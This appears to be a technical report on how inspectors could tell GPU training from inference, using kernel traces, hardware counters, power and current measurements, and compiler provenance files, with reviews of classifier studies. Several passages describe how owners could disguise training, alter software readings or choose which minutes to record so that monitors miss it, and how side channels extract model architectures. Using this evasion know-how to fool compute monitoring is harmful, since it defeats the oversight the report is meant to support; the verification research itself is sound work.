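For every trainable weight, Adam reads four numbers (the weight, its gradient and the two running averages) and writes back all but the gradient. If these are 32-bit numbers, the memory traffic is

(4 reads + 3 writes) × 4 bytes = 28 bytes per parameter

With 16-bit numbers throughout, the optimizer's memory traffic falls to 14 bytes per parameter. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces this further by storing each weight as a 16-bit number with an 8-bit correction, each gradient in 16 bits and each running average in 8. Its optimizer reads 7 bytes per parameter and writes 5, or 12 in total, apart from some small scale factors.

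At 28 bytes per parameter, the 16.8 million weights in the example layer produce 470 MB of traffic, and a model with 8 billion parameters produces 224 GB. Moving 224 GB would take a single H100 at least 67 milliseconds, though the model and its optimizer data wouldn't fit on one. The time depends on the number of trainable weights, not the number of tokens in the batch.

The Adam optimizer does about a dozen arithmetic operations per weight, or less than one for every two bytes moved. The weight-gradient multiplication does about 1,560 operations per byte if it reads each input only once, so the two load the chip very differently. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured an H200 with a current probe clamped around its power cables, which requires no kernel names or other software records. They found that the optimizer update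 was quieter than the forward and backward passes. They attribute this to the limit on memory bandwidth and call the update training's most distinctive feature.

Generating text one token at a time also reads all the weights and does little arithmetic with them, but it writes very little back, whereas 12 of the 28 bytes Adam moves per parameter are writes. An inspector could use this difference only with hardware counters that measure reads and writes separately.

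Fusion can reduce the number of kernels the optimizer launches. *Chronicals* counts six kernels per weight tensor for an unfused AdamW step, or more than 6,000 launches for a model with over 1,000 tensors. A fused version may need one launch per tensor, or a few for the whole model, but it still has to read and write the final values.

Two common choices also change the optimizer pass. Sharding makes it smaller, because each GPU stores and updates only its share of the weights. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues measured 12.5 milliseconds for a standard optimizer step on an 8-billion-parameter model sharded across H100s. Muon, a newer optimizer, multiplies matrices as part of its update, so its pass isn't purely element-wise. The sizes of those matrices come from the weights, so they stay the same when the token count changes.

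### An update inside the gradient kernel

XLA, as noted earlier, could plausibly merge a weight gradient with its update. Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, wrote a Triton kernel that does this by design:

1. Each block adds up one tile of the weight gradient in its registers.
2. It loads the matching tiles of the weights and Adam's two running averages.
3. It updates all three, writes them back and discards the gradient.

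The kernel never writes the gradient to the GPU's main memory, and the host never launches an optimizer kernel for that layer.

The GPU still has to do the work. With 16-bit numbers, a standard optimizer step moves 16 bytes per parameter, including the gradient write in the backward pass. Kukreja and colleagues reduce this to 12. In the example layer, the weight-gradient kernel would still sum over 32,768 tokens, and it would move an extra 201 MB of weights and averages.

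Engineers have good reason to use the fused kernel because it can save time and memory. On an H200 training Llama-3.1-8B with 512 tokens at a time, it cut step time from 134 to 110 milliseconds and peak memory from 60.1 to 48.4 GB. The memory saving disappeared at 4,096 tokens or more, where stored activations determined the peak.

Some training methods need the complete gradient before any update can start. GPUs that process different data must first add their gradients together. Gradient accumulation, which sums the gradients from several small batches before one update, needs memory to hold the sum. The usual form of gradient clipping limits the size of the gradient across the whole model, so it can't finish until every layer's gradient is ready. These methods bring back at least part of the separate gradient storage or update.

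### Traffic between GPUs

In data-parallel training, every GPU has a copy of the model and processes different examples. During or after the backward pass, the GPUs sum their weight gradients so that every copy receives the same update. In 16-bit format, the gradients take up 33.6 MB for the example layer and 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, regardless of the number of tokens.

Inference can also involve heavy communication, especially when several GPUs share each layer and exchange activations. The size of these activations depends on the number of tokens. A result with 2,048 numbers per token takes 134 MB for 32,768 tokens but 33 kB for eight. To identify training, an inspector can therefore look for a weight-sized sum that recurs with every update. Weight-sized traffic alone is less conclusive, because loading a model also produces it.

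A trace that shows no summing of gradients across GPUs may still come from training. A program running on one GPU has no other GPU to exchange gradients with. Kukreja and colleagues point out that in tensor parallelism, where each GPU holds part of every weight matrix and sees all the tokens, it computes the complete gradient for its part. Such a job may exchange activations and their derivatives without exchanging weight gradients.

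If the communication happens inside another kernel, counters on the links between GPUs can still measure it.

### The regularity of training steps

Training repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update, usually with tensors of the same size. The cycle took 110 milliseconds in the Llama step above, and 1.06 to 1.24 seconds in the runs Gargiulo and Kulp recorded for three models with 13 to 21 billion parameters. Those runs used gradient accumulation, so each cycle repeated the weight-gradient multiplications for two or three small batches but ran the optimizer only once.

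Other workloads also repeat at regular intervals. A server generating text runs a forward pass every few milliseconds, and many scientific programs repeat a fixed calculation. To identify training, the inspector would need to see what happens within each cycle, especially the heavy backward work followed by a lighter update.

The recording also has to be fast enough. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings from the GPU's built-in sensors, including power and memory use, once per second. Sampling at that rate can't directly show a cycle shorter than two seconds, although the averages may still differ between training and inference. A kernel trace or a fast current probe can resolve the individual phases of such a cycle.

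### What compilation and graph replay remove

The table applies these signs to four techniques from the previous sections. The megakernel column is a prediction because the large megakernels described earlier run only inference. "Node mode" is the profiler setting that lists the kernels inside a CUDA graph.

| Sign of training | Element-wise fusion | Whole-step compilation | CUDA graph | Megakernel | Data needed |
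|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight gradient** | Remains | Remains, but may include the update | Remains in node mode, usually without shapes | Loses its separate entry | Kernel times and grids; shapes from the host |
| **Twice as much backward work** | Remains | Remains, but the boundary may blur | Remains in node mode | Only the total remains | Kernel times, or energy and a token count |
| **Stored activations** | Shrink | Shrink | Memory stays reserved between replays | Probably remain in memory | Allocation log or the compiler's memory plan |
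| **Optimizer pass** | Has fewer launches | May merge with the weight gradient | Remains in node mode | Only the memory traffic remains | Kernel times, memory counters or power |
| **Gradient exchange** | Remains | Remains | Remains in node mode | Moves inside the kernel; link traffic remains | Communication kernels or link counters |
| **Step period** | Remains | Remains | Remains, often as one entry per step | Remains if each step has its own launch | Launch times or power |

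Element-wise fusion barely affects these signs because it mostly leaves the large multiplications unchanged. With a megakernel, the inspector would have to rely mainly on memory counters, link counters and power measurements, which an ordinary trace doesn't include.

### Recomputing activations

Many training programs avoid storing most activations by recalculating them during the backward pass. If AMD's block keeps only its input, it stores 134 MB instead of 2.7 GB. A model with 32 such blocks then stores about 4.3 GB instead of 86 GB, plus the temporary activations of the block it is working on. An inspector could easily mistake this for the memory use of an inference server.

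Recomputation also changes the ratio of forward to backward work. If the program repeats the whole forward pass, each layer needs 2NPM operations for the original pass, 2NPM for the repeat and 4NPM for the gradients. The work after the original forward pass is then three times the work in that pass, but half of all the multiplications have forward shapes. If the program instead saves the results of the large multiplications and recomputes only the rest, the ratio changes much less.

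Recomputation doesn't affect the weight gradient, the optimizer pass or any gradient exchange. It can also add evidence of training, because the same sequence of forward kernels runs a second time, in pieces between the backward kernels.

### Training adapters with frozen weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices beside them. Leaving out a constant scale factor, the example layer becomes

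Y = XW + XAB

With a rank of 16, a common choice, A is 2,048 by 16 and B is 16 by 8,192. Together they have 163,840 parameters, about 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

Since W doesn't change, the program doesn't need to compute XᵀG, the most distinctive large multiplication. It still needs GWᵀ to carry derivatives back to any adapters in earlier layers, so the backward pass takes about as much work as the forward pass. At 28 bytes per parameter, the optimizer traffic for this layer falls from 470 MB to 4.6 MB, and any gradient exchange shrinks by the same factor of about 100. Gargiulo and Kulp note that LoRA leaves a shorter optimizer signal in the power draw for this reason.

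The adapters have weight gradients of their own:

gradient for A = Xᵀ(GBᵀ)

gradient for B = (XA)ᵀG

Both are long, thin multiplications that sum over all 32,768 tokens. Together they take about 11 billion operations, 1% of what the full weight gradient takes. An inspector who has shapes from the host side could recognize them by their results, which are 2,048 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Without shapes, they may be hard to pick out among other small kernels.

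The stored activations are often the more visible sign. The program still needs X to train A and other intermediate results to carry derivatives backward. It also still runs the large input-gradient multiplications, at least as far back as the earliest adapter, and within each block these appear in the reverse of the forward order.

### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning job runs inference while the model generates answers. Its updates include the usual weight gradients and optimizer pass, or smaller versions of both if the program trains adapters.

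The main difficulty is recording at the right moment. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) counts a five-second recording as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, so a recording made between two updates doesn't count, even if the job is a training run.

If updates take up 10% of the time and an inspector takes 20 brief samples at random moments, the chance that every sample misses the updates is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The inspector would need 44 samples to bring it below 1%. Kimpson instead recorded continuously while a GPU switched between inference and training, with training periods between 5.1 seconds and four minutes long. Kimpson's workloads didn't include reinforcement learning, but it alternates in a similar way.

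Some companies generate answers on one group of GPUs and update the model on another. The first group then never computes weight gradients or runs an optimizer pass, but it needs the new weights after each update. For an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format, that is 16 GB per copy. An ordinary server loads its weights once and keeps them until somebody installs a new version, so frequent weight-sized transfers into a supposed inference cluster would be a reason to investigate.

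### Long prefill batches

Prefill can make inference look like training. A server that processes 32,768 prompt tokens together performs the same forward multiplication as the training step in the example, with the same shape and grid. If long prompts arrive steadily, the GPU stays busy with large multiplications, and its activity may repeat at regular intervals. The KV cache also keeps memory occupied after the forward pass ends.

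Large matrix multiplications aren't enough to identify training, because prefill uses them too. They do help to distinguish training from token-by-token generation, which often uses small batches. According to NVIDIA, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs becomes limited by memory bandwidth on an A100 at batch sizes of about 128 or less.

Gargiulo and Kulp used this harder comparison in their experiments. All their inference recordings were prefill-style forward passes without token-by-token generation, and each model ran at the same batch size as in ordinary training. The remaining differences were the backward pass and the optimizer update.

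A long prefill should therefore have no weight-shaped result summed over the whole batch, no optimizer pass and no gradient exchange. The inspector can rely on their absence only if the trace records all of the GPU's work. If the profiler dropped some kernels or the owner chose which minutes to record, these operations could have run without being recorded.

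## Experiments on identifying workloads with and without kernel names

Several research groups have built programs that identify GPU workloads. Most are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to label new recordings. The earlier work comes from computer security, where an attacker who wants to copy a company's model first has to work out its design. In more recent AI governance studies, the goal is to determine whether a chip is training a model. Only some of the methods use kernel names, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much information an inspector loses when a compiler changes the names.

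### Recognizing a model by its kernels

Anwar and colleagues built InferNet to identify a neural network's architecture, such as ResNet-50 or BERT, from the kernels it runs. They used nvprof, an older NVIDIA profiler, in a mode that combines all launches of the same kernel into one row. Each row lists the kernel's name, number of launches, total time, share of the overall time, and average, shortest and longest duration. The profile doesn't record the order in which the kernels ran.

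Even these totals reflect a model's structure. Ten forward passes of the language model RoBERTa launched `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn` 720 times and `volta_sgemm_128x128_tn` 240 times. The version with 355 million parameters has 24 layers, so each pass launched the smaller-tile kernel three times per layer and the larger-tile kernel once. GoogLeNet, an image model, spent 32% of its GPU time in a convolution kernel.

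The researchers collected 20 profiles of each model on each of two GPUs, a Tesla T4 and a Quadro RTX 8000. In the main experiment, they trained seven kinds of classifier on three quarters of the profiles and tested them on the rest. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed best. The table compares it with nearest neighbors, a simpler method that gives a profile the label of the most similar examples.

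| Data the classifier could use | Random forest | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (849 features) | 100% | 96.0% |
| GPU kernels and memory copies (447) | 100% | 98.8% |
| Calls from the host to CUDA (375) | 100% | 66.4% |
| Sensors, such as power and clock speed (27) | 61.3% | 47.3% |
| Only whether an entry was present (68) | 52.4% | 55.5% |

These results are for 60 PyTorch models. InferNet's full set of 90 adds 30 TensorFlow models, of which 24 are image models that PyTorch also has.

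The random forest's 100% result applies only to models it had already seen. The test profiles came from the same 60 models as the training profiles, on the same GPU and with the same software. Repeated runs of a model often gave identical profiles, and for most of the classifiers one example per model worked as well as 20. An inspector would often face models that no outsider has profiled.

The table also suggests that names contribute less than one might expect. Knowing only which entries appeared in a profile was enough to identify the model about half the time, so counts and durations supplied much of the remaining accuracy. The host calls contain no kernel names. Every model uses calls such as `cudaLaunchKernel`, and the random forest distinguished the models by how often the calls occurred and how long they took. Fusion and CUDA graphs would both change these counts and durations.

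Four of the classifiers needed only three features to reach nearly 100%: the total and average time of `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn`, and the total time of `splitKreduce_kernel`. Both are library kernels, which `torch.compile` keeps by default for large multiplications, so a classifier that relied on these features might still work on its output. TensorRT, or `torch.compile` with autotuning, could choose different kernels and remove the features.

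### What happened when the kernels changed

InferNet's comparison of frameworks is its closest equivalent to a test of compilation. PyTorch and TensorFlow can run the same image model with the same mathematics, but Anwar and colleagues found that they use mostly different kernels. When the random forest was trained on PyTorch profiles and tested on TensorFlow models, its accuracy was 51.6%. When it was trained on TensorFlow profiles and tested on PyTorch models, its accuracy was 41.1%.

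The random forest was better at recognizing a model's family, such as VGG or ResNet, than at naming the exact model. Its accuracy for families was 91.0% when it was trained on PyTorch profiles and tested on TensorFlow ones, and 66.9% in the reverse direction, so the profiles kept some general resemblance despite the change of kernels. Training on profiles from both frameworks returned its accuracy at naming the exact model to 100%.

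An inspector could conclude that a classifier fails on unfamiliar kernels but recovers after being trained on examples of them. Collecting those examples may be harder for graph compilers than for frameworks. A framework version comes with a limited set of library kernels, whereas TorchInductor generates new kernels for each model and includes a counter in their names. A name such as `triton_poi_fused__unsafe_view_mul_silu_2` may appear in only one model. InferNet treats each name as a separate feature, so training on this one would not help it classify a kernel whose name ends in `_3`. Splitting the name into its category and operators might work better, but only while the operators remain in the name.

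Changing the GPU also reduced accuracy. When the random forest was trained on one of the two GPUs and tested on the other, it identified 42.5% or 45.3% of models, depending on the direction. Naive Bayes, a simpler method, identified 71.4% and 74.6%. Both GPUs are from NVIDIA's 2018 Turing generation, so these figures don't show how well either method works across generations.

Anwar and colleagues also report that InferNet works on optimized models, but the optimization they tested was pruning. They set half of each model's weights to zero, trained it a little more, and found that the random forest still identified every model. Zeroing individual weights normally leaves the tensors the same size, so the framework can keep launching the same kernels. Graph compilation replaces those kernels, so this test provides little evidence about whether InferNet would work on compiled models.

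All the profiles in these tests come from inference. The tests show that kernels can reveal which model a GPU is running, but not whether such a classifier could detect that the GPU is training the model.

### Recovering layers from memory traffic

Researchers were identifying networks without kernel names several years earlier. DeepSniffer (2020) grew out of *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019). In the 2019 study, the attacker has physical access to a device and monitors the connections between the host and the GPU and between the GPU and its memory, recording the timing and addresses of transfers but not the data.

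From these records, the attacker can work out five things about each kernel:

- how long it ran
- how much data it read
- how much data it wrote
- the ratio of its input to its output
- how many kernels earlier the program had written the data it read

These measurements don't map directly to layers. A single convolution can take more than ten kernels, and NVIDIA's library selects one of seven ways to compute it at run time. A typical network in the study had between 65 and 1,500 kernels. Some layers also look similar in the measurements. Batch normalization and ReLU, for example, both write as much data as they read.

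When Hu and colleagues identified each kernel from its own measurements alone, they got about 30% wrong, and more in complex networks. They made fewer errors with a method from speech recognition that also takes the surrounding kernels into account. For example, a kernel that might be either a convolution or a ReLU is more likely to be a ReLU if it follows a batch normalization.

The researchers tested the reconstructed networks by using them to design small changes to images, meant to make the original model misclassify them. These attacks succeeded 75.9% of the time with the reconstruction, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% without it.

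Fusion would create problems for this method. A kernel that does both batch normalization and ReLU has no single correct label, and the data that would have passed between two separate kernels never reaches the memory connection. A classifier trained on fused networks could learn the new patterns, but it would need labels for combinations of layers.

Some evidence suggests that the structure of a compiled network remains visible from outside. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) describes an attack on image networks compiled into TensorRT engines and run on a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer. The researchers measured physical emissions across the surface of its chip and found several points where the signal was good enough to recover a network's architecture. All the targets were TensorRT engines, so the results don't show how much harder compilation made the task.

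### Checking a model's size with hardware counters

An inspector with access to the machine can count memory transfers using the GPU's hardware counters, without tapping any wires. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters to check whether a model is as large as its operator claims. A cloud customer, for instance, might want to know that the provider hasn't substituted a smaller model.

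The method relies on the fact that a kernel has to read the weights it uses. Suppose a language model represents each token with 1,024 numbers. In the simplest design, the matrices that produce attention's queries, keys and values then contain

3 × 1,024 × 1,024 ≈ 3.1 million weights

or 6.3 MB in 16-bit format. A model twice as wide would have to read 25.2 MB. The number of bytes doesn't depend on the kernel's name, and it should mostly survive fusion because a fused kernel needs the same weights. The checker still has to work out which kernels contain the layers of interest, which is harder if one kernel contains several of them.

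*Wave*, the project's code from sept-usc, includes tests on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models of various sizes. To check a claimed minimum size, the program searches for a smaller model that would produce the same counter readings. If it finds one, the readings don't support the claim. The researchers tested this with one claim at 75% of the true size, which the program should accept, and another at 125%, which it should reject. A separate set of 14 recordings, 13 of them disguised, tests claims about a maximum size.

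Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy, using 24 counters per kernel. It reads the counters with Nsight Compute, a tool for debugging individual kernels. The tests in Wave's code generate only two tokens per model. Rahman and Tajdari also report that Wave adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-second job would take 13 to 54 seconds. An inspector could therefore check a short sample but couldn't monitor a busy server continuously.

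Wave's accuracy also doesn't show how well its counters would separate training from inference, which is the question in the inspection setting, because Wave only distinguishes between inference workloads or checks their size. The counters may work well for that question too, since they would include the optimizer's memory traffic.

### Detecting training from nine sensor readings

Rahman and Tajdari tested the distinction between training and other work directly, with much coarser data. Their once-a-second sensor readings, mentioned earlier, consist of nine values:

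- how busy the processor and the memory were (two values)
- how much memory was in use
- power and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory (two values)
- the rate of data transfer to and from the host (two values)

None of these readings includes a kernel name, a launch or a tensor shape, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the workload. A compiler can change them by making the program faster or reducing its memory traffic, but not by renaming kernels.

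The study covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half the training runs (421) were attempts to disguise training. A random forest classified 30-second windows of readings as training or not training with 98.2% accuracy. Its accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows.

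The classifier was also accurate on GPU models absent from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each. Accuracy was 100% for eight of them and at least 99.4% for the B200. InferNet lost much more accuracy between two GPUs of the same generation, which suggests that physical readings transfer better than kernel names, although choosing between two answers is also much easier than choosing among dozens of architectures. Variety in the training data also matters here, as a classifier trained on just one consumer GPU often got fewer than half the cases right on data-centre chips.

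False alarms would be a practical problem. The classifier mislabelled 3.06% of the recordings that contained no training as training. If an inspector monitored 10,000 GPUs that were all running permitted inference, the classifier would flag about 306 of them at any moment at that rate. The inspector could raise the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more training.

Disguised training was harder to detect when the classifier hadn't seen that type of disguise before. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 types, leaving each one out of the classifier's training data in turn. Accuracy averaged 92.2% but was below 90% for five types. In the hardest cases, where the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, the classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the disguised training. Once its training data included examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise 100% of the time.

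The readings come from software on the monitored machine, so all these figures depend on the owner being unable to alter the readings. The figures also don't isolate the effect of compilation, because Rahman and Tajdari divide their results by GPU model and type of disguise, but not by whether a program ran in eager mode or went through a graph compiler.

### Measuring the supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp used the current probe described earlier, which needs no software trace, to make 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. They also made 680 recordings of disguised training and tested a classifier on each type of disguise after training it only on the others. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four types.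 For the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule. Kimpson gave a detector examples of permitted work only, and it flagged anything that looked different. On the test day, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Each study used only one GPU, and Kimpson's only AI model had 168 million parameters. Kimpson's detector can't distinguish training from other undeclared work, and it can miss training without any warning if its reference recordings are incomplete or contain training. The results also may not transfer well between studies. When Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to the new recordings, one missed an entire hidden training run, while the other detected it but also labelled all the permitted prefill as training.

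Power measurements are less useful for establishing how much work a GPU did. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared computation could fit within a power reading that honest work might also produce. For A100 GPUs, the worst-case limit was 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format, which is possible because some formats run faster than others. In an experiment, at least 0.41 times that capacity could go unnoticed. The limit fell to 0.059 times capacity under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work.

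### The missing comparison of eager and compiled runs

No published study appears to have compared how well a classifier identifies the same workloads in eager and compiled form. The existing results therefore can't show how much of the difficulty comes from lost kernel names and how much from fusion.

*Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) provides part of the method these experiments need. It runs five small inference workloads in eager mode and through TorchInductor, including a two-layer network, a pair of convolutions with batch normalization, and an attention layer. Both versions of each workload use the same inputs and number format, and the paper checks that their outputs match. It measures speed and memory but doesn't test whether the workload can be identified from a trace, and it includes no training jobs.

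To fill the gap, researchers could start with about 20 models of different sizes, including language and image models. Each model would do five jobs:

1. full training with an optimizer
2. LoRA training
3. a forward and backward pass without a weight update
4. prefill, or an ordinary forward pass for models that don't generate text
5. token-by-token generation, or small-batch inference for other models

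Batch sizes should match where possible, because otherwise the classifier might learn only that training uses larger batches. The job without a weight update would show whether a classifier detects learning or only a backward pass. Kimpson's detector, for example, flagged training even when the program discarded every update. The researchers would also need a separate set of non-AI programs, preferably including some that do large matrix multiplications.

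Each job would then run in eager mode, with the default settings of `torch.compile`, with autotuning, as a CUDA graph, and through XLA. The XLA results would need care, since rewriting a PyTorch model in JAX changes the framework as well as the compiler. Twenty models, five jobs, five ways of running them and ten repetitions would produce 5,000 recordings. At 30 seconds each, these would take about 42 hours of GPU time, excluding compilation, compared with the 117 hours that Rahman and Tajdari used.

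TensorRT and megakernels belong in a separate test. People use them almost entirely for inference, so a classifier could get a high score by recognizing the software rather than the workload. The same problem would arise if all the training workloads ran in eager mode and all the inference workloads were compiled.

To measure the effect of names, the researchers could make several versions of each recording:

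- the full trace, with the host side
- the GPU side with its original names
- the GPU side with every generated kernel called `triton_`
- the GPU side with an arbitrary number for each distinct kernel
- the GPU side with no names at all

Researchers could produce the different versions by editing the trace files, so every version would describe the same run. If they replaced kernel names with arbitrary numbers, a reader could still see repetition, such as the program launching kernel 12 once per layer. They would have to record CUDA graphs in node mode, then again in graph mode to show what the default leaves out.

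The choice of training and test data would determine what the results mean.

| The classifier learns from | The test uses | What the accuracy would show |
|---|---|---|
| Eager traces with names | Eager traces of new models | How well the method works without a compiler |
| Eager traces without names | Eager traces of new models, without names | How much the names contribute |
| Eager traces | Compiled traces of new models | Whether compilation defeats an existing classifier |
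| Compiled traces | Compiled traces of new models | Whether the evidence survives compilation |
| Compiled traces from one compiler version | The next compiler version | How often the classifier would need new examples |

The main measure of success should be the share of training jobs that the classifier detects while wrongly flagging at most 1% of other jobs. Overall accuracy would be less informative because it depends on the mix of jobs in the test. A model's recordings must not be split between the training and test data, or the experiment would repeat the weakness of InferNet's 100% result.

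Twenty models would be enough to reveal a large effect of compilation but not to prove that a classifier is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of training jobs, researchers would need to test it on about 300 independent training jobs without a miss, and ten runs of the same model don't count as ten independent jobs.

InferNet's framework test suggests that a classifier trained on whole kernel names from eager traces would do badly on compiled ones. A classifier that used durations, grid sizes and launch order would probably lose less accuracy, especially with `torch.compile`, which leaves most large matrix multiplications in separate kernels.

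## Compiler records that link kernels back to operators

The compiler determines which operators go into each kernel, and PyTorch, XLA and TensorRT can all save this information in files. Engineers use the files for debugging. An inspector could use them to interpret a trace, and may then not need to infer operators from kernel names and durations. The files can't authenticate the trace, because the owner's software writes them, and the owner could edit them or produce them by compiling a different program.

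### PyTorch's provenance tracking

A provenance record is a file in which a compiler notes where each generated kernel came from. PyTorch's *TorchInductor and AOTInductor Provenance Tracking* (2026) explains how to get one. The user sets two environment variables before starting the program: `INDUCTOR_PROVENANCE=1` turns on the tracking, and `TORCH_TRACE` gives a folder for the log. A separate tool called tlparse then turns the log into web pages and text files, including these four:

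- **`before_pre_grad_graph.txt`** is the graph before optimization, which is still close to the programmer's code.
- **`after_post_grad_graph.txt`** is the graph after optimization, made up of the operators that TorchInductor turns into kernels.
- **`inductor_output_code.txt`** contains the generated kernels and the wrapper code that launches them.
- **`inductor_provenance_tracking_node_mappings.json`** links the nodes of the two graphs to the kernels.

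tlparse can show the graphs and the code side by side and highlight the parts that correspond. Another file gives the lines of source code behind each kernel. Because a program may launch the same kernel many times, PyTorch adds a number to the kernel's name for each call, such as `:1` or `:467`, and repeats it in a comment in the generated code.

The tracking covers Triton kernels, kernels for the host processor, and "combo" kernels, which merge several kernels into one. Library kernels aren't on that list, though the wrapper code still contains the calls to them. In May 2025, PyTorch described the tracking as a prototype that worked only with the latest nightly build, so a company using an older version may not be able to supply this record.

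torch-spyre's *Inductor Debug Artifacts* describes a second setting, `TORCH_COMPILE_DEBUG=1`. The torch-spyre project adapts TorchInductor to IBM's Spyre AI chip, but this setting belongs to PyTorch itself. It creates a folder for each compiled graph, containing the ATen operators and TorchInductor's loops before and after fusion. An inspector could compare the two versions of the loops to see which operators the compiler merged.

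### The compile cache

TorchInductor also saves its generated code in a cache on the host's disk, whether or not anyone has turned on debugging. AMD's TraceLens looks for the cache in several places, including a folder in `/tmp` named after the user. It extracts three things from the code of each kernel:

- a comment listing the original operators, such as `Original ATen: [aten.mul, aten.silu]`
- size hints, which give the approximate number of elements
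- a signature with the number format of each tensor, where a name like `in_out_ptr0` marks a tensor that the kernel both reads and overwrites

These details are less exact than the shapes in a trace. For the RMSNorm kernel in AMD's transformer block, the cache gives 268,500,992 bytes of memory traffic and the trace gives 268,439,552. The figures are close only by coincidence, because two errors in the cache-based estimate nearly cancel. When TraceLens works from the cache, it counts the 2,048 learned weights as if they were as large as the whole input, which adds about 134 MB. It also counts only one number written per row, which removes about 134 MB.

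The cached file for a whole graph is more useful because it includes the wrapper code. According to PyTorch, the file also contains code that generates random inputs, so engineers can run the kernels without the model's weights or data.

If TorchInductor finds a finished compilation in its cache, it reuses the result and writes no new debug files. An inspector who asks the owner to turn on debugging and restart the server could therefore receive an empty folder, unless the owner also disables the cache.

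### Following one kernel to the backward pass

PyTorch's guide to provenance tracking doesn't print the contents of a mapping file, so this example is constructed. Suppose a model computes

Y = sin(XW)

where X has 512 examples of 1,024 numbers each, and W is 1,024 by 4,096. The product H = XW is then 512 by 4,096. The trace contains a GPU kernel with the generic name `triton_`.

1. **Find the host event.** The correlation ID leads to an event called `triton_poi_fused_cos_mul_0`. If the owner recorded shapes, the event also gives the number of elements, 2,097,152, which is 512 × 4,096. As noted earlier, a kernel with this name could still belong to inference.
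2. **Find the compiled graph.** The name isn't enough, since kernel numbers restart in every graph. AMD found a `kernel_file` field in traces from PyTorch 2.11, which should give the location of the kernel's code. PyTorch writes each kernel's location as a comment in the compiled file that uses it, so the inspector can search the compiled files for it.
3. **Read the mapping.** In the mapping file for that graph, the entry for `triton_poi_fused_cos_mul_0:1` leads to two nodes, `cos` and `mul`.
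4. **Read the graph around those nodes.** The `cos` node takes H, which the forward pass saved. The `mul` node multiplies the result by `tangents_1`, PyTorch's usual name for a derivative that enters a backward graph. A matrix multiplication then combines the product with Xᵀ and returns a 1,024 by 4,096 result.

These operations match the derivative of the model. If G is the derivative of the loss with respect to Y, then

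derivative with respect to H = G · cos(H)

weight gradient = Xᵀ(G · cos(H))

The kernel computes the first line, so it belongs to the backward pass. The matrix multiplication after it sums over all 512 examples and produces a result with the shape of W, so the program is also computing a weight gradient.

The source lines would be less helpful here. The programmer wrote a sine but no cosine, so the nearest source line is in the forward pass. An inspector who relied only on the file of source lines could assign this kernel to the wrong phase.

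The lookup also doesn't show that the weights changed. The inspector would need to find the optimizer to show that. In one training benchmark, PyTorch reports three compiled files, one each for the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer. An optimizer in eager mode would have no compiled file, so the inspector would have to look for it in the trace.

With a complete host-side trace, the inspector could identify the phase sooner, because the kernel launch would appear inside a `CompiledFunctionBackward` event. AMD's *The Trace2Tree data model* describes how TraceLens uses only the trace to link kernels to host operators, and backward operators to forward ones. The inspector could then use the mapping file to find out what the kernel computed.

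An inspector with only the GPU side of the trace can't look up kernels by name if every generated kernel is called `triton_`. The inspector would have to match the order and grid sizes of the launches to the sequence of calls in the wrapper code, which could work for a regular model but would take much longer.

### XLA's HLO dumps

XLA saves its intermediate graphs when the user sets the flag `--xla_dump_to` to a folder. OpenXLA's *Dump HLO Computations* explains that by default XLA writes each module as text twice, before the first optimization and after the last. The user can also request a copy after every compiler step, which produces many files.

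XLA normally names its own kernels after instructions in the optimized graph, so it doesn't need a separate mapping file for them. For a kernel called `triton_gemm_dot_6`, an inspector would search the optimized text for `triton_gemm_dot.6`, read the operations inside the fusion, and check their metadata for a path containing `transpose(jvp(...))`. The pre-optimization text shows the program before XLA rearranged it.

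A third file describes the buffer assignment, XLA's plan for where each result will be stored in memory. The assignment could show whether the program stores activations for a backward pass.

The file names include the name of the compiled function, so the inspector can usually find the right module. The set may be incomplete because JAX leaves out very small computations unless the user changes another setting.

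XLA can also save snapshots, which contain a module and its actual inputs. The inputs to a compiled training step normally include the model's weights and a batch of training data. An inspector doesn't need these inputs to identify the operators, so an agreement could exclude snapshots.

### TensorRT's engine inspector

TensorRT's record comes from the engine file. NVIDIA's *Engine Tools and Debugging* describes the engine inspector, a programming interface that loads an engine and prints information about its layers. A human inspector could use this interface long after the build, but would see only the level of detail that the owner chose when building the engine.

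NVIDIA's example shows how much the level matters. At the default setting, the first layer appears only as `__mye15868_conv_act_pool_myl0_2`. A reader could guess that this means a convolution, an activation function and pooling. At the detailed setting, the same entry also includes:

- an input image of 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels
- 64 convolution filters, each 3 × 7 × 7, stored as 8-bit constants
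- an output with 64 channels of 56 by 56 numbers
- the name of the tactic, `sm80_trt_conv_act_pool_v3_tile_rows_8_tile_cols_120`
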